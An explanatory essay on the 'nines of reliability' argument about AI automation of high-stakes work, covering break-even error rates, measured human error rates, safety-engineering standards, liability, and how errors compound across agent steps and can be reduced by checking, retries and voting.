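# How Reliable AI Must Be Before It Can Take Over High-Stakes Work

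## What the argument claims

Engineers often measure a system's reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time has two. In the last few years, people who build and study artificial intelligence have used this measure to explain why AI models could score well on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with known answers) and still take over little of the work their scores suggested they could do.

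The explanation is called the "nines of reliability" argument. It concerns high-stakes work, where the harm from one error can far outweigh the effort of doing the task once. Examples of such errors are a wrong drug dose, a payment to the wrong account, and a security hole in a program that millions of people use. According to the argument, an AI system must fail very rarely before it can do this work unsupervised, and getting from 90 to 99.9 percent success takes so long that it largely determines when the work is automated. If that is right, a benchmark score of 90 percent is weak evidence that deployment is near.

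### Counting in nines

Each nine cuts the error rate, the share of attempts that fail, by a factor of ten.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 |

The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so 95 percent success is about 1.3 nines, and halving the error rate always adds about 0.3. The later steps can matter a good deal, even though they look trivial as percentages. The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out in *The March of Nines*, a post on his blog The Technium, that an electricity supply with three nines fails for a whole working day each year, while one with four nines fails for about an hour.

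Each additional nine in the table prevents fewer failures than the one before. Going from one nine to two removes 900 failures in 10,000 attempts, while going from three to four removes nine. If every failure cost the same small sum, hardly anyone would pay for the later nines. They are worth having when a single failure is very expensive, so the argument applies mainly to high-stakes work.

The number of nines depends on the unit it is measured over. Kelly puts human drivers at about one injury collision per million miles and one death per 100 million miles, which is six nines per mile for injuries and eight for deaths. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, uses a different figure of one human mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. Those two rates match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year.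 That driver has between five and six nines per mile but less than one nine per year, because the chance of a mistake in any given year is roughly one in seven.

Software raises the same difficulty. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little guidance, produces work much faster than a person does. Patel observes that an agent that made one serious mistake in seven years' worth of human output would make it in far less than seven years. An error rate needs a unit, such as steps, tasks or miles, before anyone can compare it with what a job requires.

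### The tool that fails one time in ten

Programmers know the argument from their own tools. A tool that works 90 percent of the time feels finished when its author runs it by hand a few times, because five runs will all succeed about 59 percent of the time. When she runs it several hundred times in an automated sweep, or chains it to other tools in a script, something breaks every few minutes. She spends the time she hoped to save finding and repairing the failures. Getting to 99 percent is slow because the remaining failures have little in common, and each kind needs its own fix.

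A chatbot that invents an answer once in ten queries causes a worse problem, because its user can't tell the invented answer from the nine good ones and has to look up all ten. A demonstration hides this problem because the presenter can choose tasks the system does well and needs it to work only once. Impressive demos can also mislead forecasters, because they show tasks that a model completes nine times in ten. The difficulty of the tasks a model can complete at that rate may rise faster than the difficulty of those it can complete 999 times in 1,000.

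### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known version of the argument in the October 2025 interview. Patel asked him why self-driving had taken a decade, and Karpathy replied that it had taken longer and was not done. Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself in 1986. Karpathy recalled taking a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking the product was very close.

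He explains the gap by saying that a demo that works 90 percent of the time has reached only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines (he is not sure which), with more still to go. He describes much of the work as putting the system in contact with the real world, finding where it goes wrong, and fixing those failures.

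Taken literally, equal work per nine means that a team with a 90 percent demo has done a third of the work needed for three nines and a fifth of the work needed for five. But a team whose effort or tools improve every year will get through later nines faster, so each nine need not take the same time. Critics focus on this point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks Karpathy's whole outlook leaves out the acceleration of AI progress, with investment growing and AI already speeding up the research. He says Karpathy's estimate of a decade until agents really work "seems like an eternity".

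Kelly reports that, in workplace folklore, each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, but that some technologists believe each takes ten times as much as the one before. Under the second rule, each nine takes more work than all the earlier ones combined. He plausibly argues that the work does not shrink because an organisation cannot reach the next nine by doing more of what it already does. To move a web service from 99.9 to 99.99 percent uptime, for example, it needs new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and new work habits. Neither Kelly nor Karpathy offers measurements, though, and the two rules imply very different dates for reaching a given level of reliability.

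### The premises

Without the examples of cars and scripts, the argument has four premises and a conclusion. Each corresponds to something a person would have to find out to decide whether to deploy a system.

1. **High-stakes jobs need very low error rates.** The decision-maker tests this by setting the rate: working out what an error costs in the job at hand, and how often the job can bear one.
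2. **Systems with good benchmark scores still fail much more often than that.** To find out, she has to test the system on the work itself, and to estimate how errors add up when a task takes many steps.
3. **Each further nine is slow to win.** This is a forecast, and she can check it only against the record of past improvement.
4. **People cannot cheaply make up the difference.** She tests this by costing human review, by seeing how well the system can pass hard cases to a person, and by checking whether a second AI would catch the first one's errors or repeat them.
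5. **Therefore reliability largely decides when AI takes over high-stakes work.** Here the evidence is what has happened so far, in company deployments and with self-driving cars.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone can accept that high-stakes work requires more nines of reliability, that AI doesn't have them yet, and that they will come slowly, but still expect early deployment if they think checking the AI's work takes little effort.

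People make mistakes all the time yet hold high-stakes jobs, so it is not obvious why AI would need very low error rates to do the same work. A contributor to the forum thread *Reliability is way more important than people realized* gives two explanations. The first is that organisations have shaped jobs around human unreliability, so that a mistake is less often fatal. If so, an AI system might benefit from some of the same protection and not need to be as reliable as the stakes suggest. It is hard to say in general how much it would benefit, because a safeguard designed for tired clerks may miss the mistakes a language model makes. The second explanation supports the case for very low error rates. It is that people are much better than AI at detecting and correcting errors, so a person who slips often may still deliver sound work.

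The gap between benchmark scores and the required rates is hard to document. METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR's Thomas Kwa writes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that nobody can fit such time horizons at 99 percent and above without much larger and better benchmarks. Even the 80 percent figure began as something of an afterthought, and it comes from the same simple curve as the 50 percent figure because there are too few tasks to support a more flexible one. So the public numbers describe systems at around 90 percent reliability or below. Reliability of 99 or 99.9 percent is mostly unmeasured, which a cautious buyer will treat as a reason to wait, but the missing measurements do not show that a system fails.

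If more computing power alone could make AI reliable enough, the slowness premise would fail, and reliability would delay automation only until someone paid for a larger model or longer checking. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of this to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Suppose a small engineering team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but it triple-checked everything and so was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan agreed that this would convince him, because he did not expect cost barriers to last. But he had seen nothing to suggest that compute alone could solve reliability at the time without new innovations.

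### Unattended automation and supervised use

Distinguishing two ways of using AI resolves much of the disagreement. In *unattended automation*, the system's output takes effect without a person checking it first, while in *supervised use* a person does check it. The argument applies most strongly to unattended automation. In supervised use, a system can be useful despite frequent errors, as a search engine is when it returns many bad results and the user discards them.

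The claim that people cannot make up the difference without spending much time or money is about supervised use, and it is older than Karpathy's interview. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel that if AI had created little economic value by 2030, his best explanation would be reliability, because people would "still have to look over the answers and double-check everything." He thought this outcome unlikely, but he had identified the deciding factor, which is the time and money a person spends checking whether an answer is right.

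Karpathy expects automation to increase gradually rather than in one jump, along what he calls an "autonomy slider". In call centres, where the work is digital, repetitive and fairly self-contained, he would expect AI to handle about 80 percent of the volume and pass the other 20 percent to people, with each person supervising five AIs. Zvi accepts this as a stage that some jobs will go through for a while. Kelly describes a similar slider for cars. At one nine, every car has a minder in it. At three nines, one remote minder looks after six cars, and with many more nines, a few people cover tens of thousands. He gives no source for these ratios, so they are best taken as an illustration that further nines can gradually reduce the number of supervisors per machine, well before machines can run without any.

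Patel and Zvi disagree about how expensive the remaining people become. Patel speculated that when AI does 99 percent of a job and the last 1 percent needs someone with years of training, that person's wage ought to rise steeply, because everything else depends on them. Zvi replied that this happens only where such people are scarce, as in radiology. If almost anyone can do the remaining 1 percent, and automation has left many people looking for work, the wage may drop quite low.

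### Early concessions

In the interview, Karpathy says the wide gap between demo and product appears where the consequences of failure are too severe, and that many industries, tasks and jobs "maybe don't have that property." Software includes both kinds of work. It matters little if a weekend project breaks, but a mistake in production code can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people, and he calls the possible harm almost unbounded. The argument is therefore not a prediction about the automation of work in general, and the share of the economy it covers is an open question.

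A second concession is that the kind of failure matters. Suppose a programmer writes a crude web scraper, a program that clicks through pages at fixed positions and copies the value that follows a known phrase. It works on 90 percent of 10,000 pages and reports an error on the rest because it finds no value. She has to do only those 1,000 pages by hand. Now suppose that it instead returns a wrong value on those 1,000 pages, with no warning. To find them she must check all 10,000, so she has saved little or no work. The success rate is 90 percent, or one nine, in both cases, but the rate of *undetected errors*, wrong outputs that no check or person flags before they take effect, is different. For much work, the required number of nines should apply to this rate.

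A fair objection is that even loud failures, the kind people notice, are a nuisance. The largest jump in effort comes when a process goes from never needing a person to sometimes needing one, because somebody then has to be on hand. After that, the effort grows more slowly as the company builds better tools for handling exceptions and hands the work to other staff. So partial automation can still work if failures are loud, but the argument about full automation is roughly unchanged.

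Karpathy has since become less pessimistic about agents, at least for coding. In the October interview he said that they just didn't work. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he went from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80 percent to agents in December. Willison (2026) quotes him in February as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since." This is one programmer's experience, but it is some evidence against the view that slow gains in reliability would hold back every kind of adoption.

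It is less of a problem for the argument about unattended work. Karpathy also warned that anyone whose code matters should watch the agents "like a hawk". The Decoder reports that their mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors to subtle conceptual ones, like those a hasty junior developer makes. These are harder to spot than errors that stop a program from running, so better models may make supervised use more attractive while making each remaining error harder to find.

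Insiders disagree about whether a lack of nines is what limited AI agents. In 2024 Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that models needed a few more nines to be really useful and trustworthy. A year later, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel put the same point to Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas. Douglas, who had earlier blamed a lack of nines himself, said that in retrospect it was probably not what limited the agents. He now pointed to missing context and to tasks that were too sprawling, with changes across many files and a lot of discovery. Bricken still thought the problem was a lack of nines.

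A model that scores 90 percent may be able to do every task but slip a tenth of the time, or it may be unable to do one kind of task in ten. In the first case, engineers can reduce the error rate. In the second, improving the model on the other nine kinds will not help with the tenth, which may become possible all at once when a better model arrives.

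## Working out how low the error rate must be

Four numbers determine the break-even error rate for an AI system in a given job: a person's cost per task, the AI's cost per task, the person's error rate, and the cost of an error. If the AI makes errors less often than the break-even rate, running it unattended is cheaper than employing the person.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a person does a task for a cost H and gets it wrong with probability p, and each error causes a loss L. A task done by the person then costs H + pL on average. If the AI costs A per task and errs with probability q, a task done by the AI costs A + qL. The AI is cheaper when

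A + qL < H + pL

Subtracting A from both sides and dividing by L gives the largest error rate the AI can have:

q < p + (H − A) / L

The AI's error rate can exceed the person's by at most the money the AI saves on each task divided by the loss from each error.

Suppose a clerk costs $5 per task and makes an error 1 percent of the time, an AI costs $0.50 per task, and an error costs $100 to fix. The AI saves $4.50 per task before errors, so its error rate can be 4.50 / 100, or 4.5 percentage points, higher than the clerk's. At 5.5 percent, more than five times the clerk's rate, the AI breaks even, since either option costs $6 per task once errors are included.

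If the loss rises to $50,000 and the person errs only 0.1 percent of the time, the allowance shrinks to 4.50 / 50,000, or 0.009 percent, so the AI may err about 0.109 percent of the time. At that rate, either option costs $55 per task. Errors account for $50 of that when the person does the work, so a saving of $4.50 hardly matters. The table below varies the loss and keeps the costs and the 0.1 percent human error rate fixed.

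| Loss per error | Highest error rate at which the AI pays |
|---|---|
| $100 | 4.6% |
| $1,000 | 0.55% |
| $10,000 | 0.145% |
| $50,000 | 0.109% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.10045% |

As the stakes rise, the allowed error rate approaches the human error rate rather than zero. In this example the AI never needs to be more than 99.9 percent reliable, however expensive an error becomes, because the person it replaces is no more reliable than that. Cheaper AI makes little difference when the stakes are high. Even a free system could err only 0.11 percent of the time when an error costs $50,000. But if the AI costs more than the person, the allowance is negative and the AI has to be more accurate than the person.

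The rule treats the AI's price as fixed, but greater accuracy usually costs more. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a firm that starts with a general-purpose AI model and pays to make it more accurate at one task. Each improvement costs more than the last, while the labour it saves grows only in proportion to the improvement. If a further improvement would cost more than it saves before the AI is accurate enough to work alone, the cheapest choice is to stop there and keep people for the rest of the work. This theoretical result assumes that costs climb steeply at high accuracy. Karpathy's march of nines is an informal version of the same assumption.

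The loss is often the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, but one can instead calculate the loss at which using AI breaks even. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does this for work in which a person uses an AI tool, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. The same calculation works for unattended automation. An AI that saves $4.50 per task and errs 2 percent of the time, against a person's 1 percent, saves money overall as long as an error costs less than $450. A manager who can't estimate the average cost of an error may still be sure that it is well above or well below $450.

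A job can also have several kinds of error, each with its own limit. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, calculates how often each kind could happen before its cost wiped out the $3.49 that a delivery earns. The robot could spoil the food on 9.8 percent of its runs. It could hit a pedestrian and cause a minor injury on 3.7 percent, a moderate injury on 0.52 percent or a serious one on 0.12 percent. Each limit assumes that nothing else goes wrong, so the real limits are lower. The limits also depend heavily on the cost assigned to each error. The figure for serious injuries implies a cost of about $2,900 each, which seems low, and a cost ten times higher would cut the permitted rate tenfold. An overall success rate would hide these differences because it would count spoiled food and a serious injury as one failure each.

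### How often people make errors

When errors do serious damage, the highest acceptable error rate for the AI is close to the human rate, so a decision-maker needs to know the human rate fairly accurately. Researchers have measured it in several high-stakes jobs, and it is often higher than an outsider would guess.

For diagnosis, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients whom a Swiss emergency department had admitted to an internal medicine ward. They compared the emergency diagnosis with the diagnosis on leaving the ward, or after 28 days. They did not count a change if nobody could reasonably have made the later diagnosis at the time. The two diagnoses still disagreed for 10.1 percent of patients. The emergency doctors' average age was under 28, and the later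 diagnosis can be wrong too.

Patients who need a hospital bed are also harder to diagnose than most. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7 percent of all emergency visits in the United States involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3 percent of patients suffer serious, preventable harm as a result. By that estimate, about one diagnostic error in 20 causes serious harm.

Researchers usually measure medication errors by having observers watch nurses give drugs and compare each dose with what the doctor ordered. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a systematic review of studies published up to 2011, gives a median error rate of 10.5 percent of doses, not counting doses given at the wrong time. In *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, the rate was 27.6 percent with wrong-time errors and 7.5 percent without them. About 6 percent of the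 errors were serious, and the rest were unlikely to cause lasting harm.

Measured human error rates depend heavily on how errors are counted, as figures from pharmacies show. *Impact of Dispensing Services in an Independent Community Pharmacy* cites an American study that found about four errors a day in a pharmacy filling 250 prescriptions a day, or 1.6 percent. In Sweden, where the law requires pharmacies to report their errors, staff reported about 15 for every 100,000 items in December 2007, according to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*. The American rate is roughly a hundred times higher. The more likely explanation for most of the difference is that staff can report only the errors they notice, though Swedish pharmacists may well be more careful too. A firm that takes its human error rate from its own incident reports could therefore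 hold the AI to a stricter standard than its staff meet.

Clerical work has far lower error rates. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies from 1978 to 2008 that compared research databases with their sources. When one person typed in the data, 0.29 percent of fields were wrong, and when two people typed it independently and a third settled any differences, 0.14 percent were. When people read medical records and picked out the relevant facts, the rate was 6.57 percent. These rates are per field, and a form has many fields, so the share of forms with an error is higher. The human rate also depends on the process, so if a firm pays two people to enter everything, the AI has to match their combined rate, though it also saves both wages.

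Auditors' error rates depend mainly on what counts as an error. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US public companies, records a deficiency when an auditor signed off without enough evidence. In 2025, it found deficiencies in 8 percent of the audits it inspected from the four largest firms, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

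Even the improvement is disputed. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a deficiency rate of between 14 and 17 percent. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The centre represents the audit profession and has an interest in the lower figure, and some false accounts will never be discovered. Still, if failure means a deficient audit, auditors in the largest firms fail 8 percent of the time, and if it means a restatement, the six firms inspected fail about 0.3 percent of the time.

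Tax preparers do worst. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) analysed official audit data for 2006 to 2009 and found errors in 60 percent of professionally prepared returns, against 50 percent of those that taxpayers prepared themselves, according to its *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026). People with complicated finances are probably more likely to hire help, so this doesn't show that the professionals are less competent. But in 2014 GAO also sent undercover staff to 19 randomly chosen preparers, a sample too small to generalise from, and only two worked out the correct refund, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *GAO Paid Tax Preparers More Likely to Err Than You* (2014).

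Government employees had trouble with tax questions too. Inspectors made unannounced visits to the tax authority's help centres in 2025, and staff gave wrong guidance in 28 of the 61 visits where they tried to help (Bramwell, 2026, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). Of those 28 wrong answers, 20 were to one question, about recovering a share of a joint refund. People, like AI systems, can be reliable on most of a job and fail regularly on one part of it.

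Most of these rates amount to three nines of reliability or less, and some to less than one. That seems to weaken the argument's first premise, that high-stakes jobs need very low error rates. However, most drug errors in hospitals do little harm, and an AI with the same error rate might make more of the dangerous ones. So a comparison between AI and humans has to use the same definition of failure, the same unit and the same kind of case for both, as Waymo tries to do when it compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. Where possible, it should also use the errors that do real damage. For emergency diagnosis, the figure to beat would then be nearer 0.3 percent than 5.7 percent.

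### What safety engineers require

Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants also set limits on failure rates, and theirs are far lower. US and European regulators require that a catastrophic system failure on a large passenger aircraft be "extremely improbable", which under their guidance means about one in a billion per flight hour.

This number comes from the accident record. When regulators developed the target, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit is therefore one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure and one in ten million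 for the whole aircraft. Like the break-even rule at high stakes, the target is based on how safe the existing system is.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep people safe, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The level depends on how often the system fails when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and on its dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often or all the time.

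| Level | Failures when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Each safety integrity level (SIL) adds a nine to the required reliability. To choose a level, engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the system and how often they can tolerate it. If a reactor would overheat dangerously once in ten years, and the company can tolerate an accident once in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act, which is SIL 3. A shutdown system needs only one to five nines each time it has to act because dangerous conditions are already rare.

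The hourly figures would apply to an AI that acts continuously, and they become very strict if it acts often. Suppose an AI adjusts a plant's valves 60 times an hour and no other safeguard would stop its mistakes from causing an accident. To qualify even for SIL 1, it could make a dangerous error no more than once in 6 million adjustments. No human operator is that reliable, which is partly why plants have automatic shutdown systems. The SIL figures apply if the AI replaces the shutdown system. If it replaces only the operator, it makes sense to compare its error rate with the operator's.

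These standards are hard to apply directly to AI, though. Aviation guidance does not assign failure probabilities to software. It requires more rigorous development and testing for software whose failure would do more harm, and IEC 61508 likewise recommends stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. AI systems also change more often than aircraft parts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability figure is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They add that when a firm changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

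### When the average loss misleads

The break-even rule uses the average loss per error, which is hard to learn from experience when a few errors cause most of the damage. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other one costs $50 million. The average is then about $50,100, and if people err 0.1 percent of the time, the AI can err about 0.109 percent of the time and still break even. A firm that reviews its last 500 errors has a 61 percent chance of finding no $50 million error among them. In that case it would put the average loss at $100 and conclude that the AI can err 4.6 percent of the time, about 42 times the true limit. The firm would do better to estimate the cost of the worst plausible error than to rely on past losses.

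Averages also mislead when an error could bankrupt the firm or kill someone. The rule adds up savings and losses over many tasks, but a bankrupt firm can't make up its loss with later savings. In such cases it makes more sense to limit the chance of any disaster. If a firm handles a million tasks a year and its owners will accept a 1 percent chance of a ruinous error each year, such errors can occur in no more than about one in 100 million tasks, which is eight nines of reliability. The same limit applies to human workers, though a firm may have a century of experience suggesting that its staff meet it and no such record for an AI.

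The loss also depends on how easily someone can undo an error. A bank that holds AI-approved transfers for an hour and lets customers cancel them will lose less from each mistake. If the hold cut the average loss from $50,000 to $1,000, the table above would allow an error rate about five times higher. Adding a delay may be much easier than making the AI five times as accurate. Some acts, like giving an injection or publishing a secret, can't be undone, so the firm has to rely on the error rate.

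The break-even error rate is the same for ten tasks as for ten million, but a rare fault appears much sooner in a busy system. *Five Nine Problems*, an essay on software reliability, describes code its author wrote that failed on one input in 65,536. Code review and some random testing missed the fault, and it caused an error within an hour of going live. An AI model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices, while a clerk's bad habit affects only her own cases. Cheap AI also encourages firms to do more of the work, so total errors can rise even if the AI errs less often than people did. The firm keeps the savings from the extra work, but customers or patients may bear much of the harm. If the firm counts only its own losses, it will accept an error rate that the people affected would not.

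### A stricter standard for machines

Liability law can make the firm bear those losses. The best-known case on AI so far is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount later, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. Pan and colleagues list this error among recent AI failures. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

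The decision suggests that a firm can't escape a loss by blaming its AI, though it does not bind other courts and the sum was small. It doesn't hold machines to a higher standard than people, because an airline would normally be responsible for wrong advice from its employees too. In some professions, however, responsibility for an AI's mistakes could leave a firm worse off than before. A misdiagnosis by a careful doctor is often not negligent, and when it is, the doctor or her insurer may pay. If a hospital replaces her with an AI, the hospital and the AI's developer have to bear that cost or divide it between them, and courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for a system that nobody expects to be perfect.

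Suppose, then, that an AI error costs the firm k times as much as the same error by a person. The break-even rule becomes

q < (pL + H − A) / (kL)

With the earlier figures of $50,000 per human error and a 0.1 percent human error rate, an AI whose errors cost three times as much can err only about 0.036 percent of the time. As the stakes rise, this limit approaches the human error rate divided by k, the ratio of the cost of an AI error to the cost of a human error. The AI may therefore have to be much more reliable than a person; if k is ten, it would need to be right about 99.99 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for a person.

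Apart from legal costs, k could exceed one because customers and the public react more strongly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster, for example to predict how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Participants stood to earn only small bonuses, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a hospital or a bank. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they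 could adjust its forecasts slightly.

The evidence on blame is more mixed. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) reports how participants assigned blame for fatal accidents in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. If people react the same way to other kinds of work, a firm could reduce the blame on its AI by appointing a human supervisor, even if the supervisor catches hardly any errors.

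## How errors add up over many steps

The break-even error rate applies to a whole task, but an AI agent usually works in steps, such as opening a file, finding a figure and entering it in a form. If one wrong step ruins the task, each step has to be far more reliable than the task as a whole.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps and the system gets each one right with probability p. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance of getting every step right is pⁿ. For example, a system that is 99 percent reliable at each step will get all ten steps of a ten-step task right about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰).

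| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

A task with ten times as many steps needs one more nine of reliability at each step to succeed as often. When the error rate allowed for the whole task is small, dividing it by the number of steps gives a close estimate of the error rate allowed at each step. A 100-step task that must succeed 99 percent of the time therefore needs about 99.99 percent reliability at each step. In the earlier example where an error cost $50,000, the AI could fail on about 0.109 percent of tasks. If each task took 50 steps, it could get only about one step in 46,000 wrong.

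The number of steps depends on how the work is divided. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives the example of a waiter. His work can be treated as one task that he does properly 97 percent of the time, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment), each of which he does properly about 99 percent of the time. The customer faces about a 3 percent chance of a mistake either way, but the error rate per step is 3 percent in the first case and about 1 percent in the second.

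### When a wrong step does not ruin the task

Multiplying the success rates of each step gives the chance of completing a task only if every error is fatal, which is true of some jobs and not others. If only one error in ten does lasting damage, a system that errs on 1 percent of steps makes a fatal error on 0.1 percent of them, and it completes 100 steps safely about 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. A task may also succeed despite a limited number of errors. If each of 100 steps has a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance of making no more than two errors is 92 percent.

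Jobs like cooking, drumming and programming have a low tolerance for error, but they do tolerate some. Some economists think that most jobs are unforgiving. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, says that nobody wants a cook who follows most of a recipe, a drummer who is mostly on the beat or a programmer whose code partly works. He's right that these people would lose their jobs, but they fail far more than once. A drummer who misses one beat in a concert will probably be hired again, and companies routinely sell programs with known bugs.

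The other assumption, that errors are independent, can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low. Suppose an agent does ten-step tasks and gets 1 percent of all steps wrong. If the errors are independent, about 10 percent of the tasks fail. But if all the errors come from one task in 100 that the agent doesn't understand, where it gets every step wrong, only 1 percent of the tasks fail. If instead an early mistake or a long history of earlier steps confuses the agent, later steps will fail more often than a test of single steps suggests, and long tasks will fail more often than the table implies.

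### Checking each step and trying again

Engineers can often keep errors from compounding by checking each step before starting the next. For example, a program might confirm that an invoice adds up or run tests on code. If the check finds an error, the AI tries the step again.

Let e be the chance that an attempt is wrong and d the share of wrong attempts that the check catches. Assume for now that the check never rejects a right answer. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

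- It is right, with probability 1 − e.
- It is wrong and the check misses it, with probability e(1 − d).
- It is wrong and the check catches it, with probability ed, and the AI starts the step again.

Let u be the chance that the step eventually ends in an undetected error. Either the first attempt produces one, or the check catches the first attempt and a later one produces it. So u = e(1 − d) + ed × u, and solving for u gives

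u = e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

If the AI errs on 1 percent of steps and the check catches 90 percent of those errors, then u, the share of accepted steps that are wrong, is 0.001 / 0.991, or about 0.1 percent. The check raises the reliability of each step from 99 to about 99.9 percent, and the chance of completing a 100-step task without error from 37 to about 90 percent. A check that caught 99 percent of errors would raise the reliability of each step to about 99.99 percent.

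The retries add almost no work, because the AI needs only 1 / (1 − ed) attempts per step on average, which is 0.9 percent more than with no check. If the check also rejected 5 percent of right answers, the AI would need about 6 percent more attempts than with no check, and the undetected error rate would barely change. This seriously challenges the premise that each extra nine of reliability is slow to gain, since a check that someone can write in an afternoon may improve reliability as much as switching to a far better model.

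Checking works only under three conditions, though. The first is that the check takes little time and effort. A computer can add up an invoice almost instantly, but finding out whether a legal memo has missed an important case may take as long as writing the memo. A second AI model can check the work quickly, but it may miss the same errors that the first one makes.

The second condition is that the step can be undone, or that the check happens before the step takes effect. An agent can rewrite a paragraph repeatedly, but it can't take back an email it has already sent to a client.

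The third is that a retry has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Suppose the 1 percent of errors all come from steps the AI gets wrong every time because it lacks a fact it needs. Each wrong answer has a one in ten chance of getting past the check, and the AI keeps trying until one does. Every such step then ends in an undetected error, so the undetected error rate is 1 percent, the same as with no check. If the system instead stopped after the first failed check and called a person, the undetected error rate would fall to 0.1 percent, and the person would handle 0.9 percent of the steps. Unlimited retries can turn detected errors into undetected ones, so it is safer to allow only one or two.

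### A million steps without an error

Voting is another way to correct errors, and it needs no separate check. The system asks for several answers to the same step and takes the most common one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get a small language model through more than a million steps in a row without a mistake.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves for D disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Researchers at Apple had already given the puzzle to leading models of early 2025, asking each for the full list of moves. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models usually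 succeeded with up to five or six disks, and their success rate then fell to zero, even though eight disks take only 255 moves.

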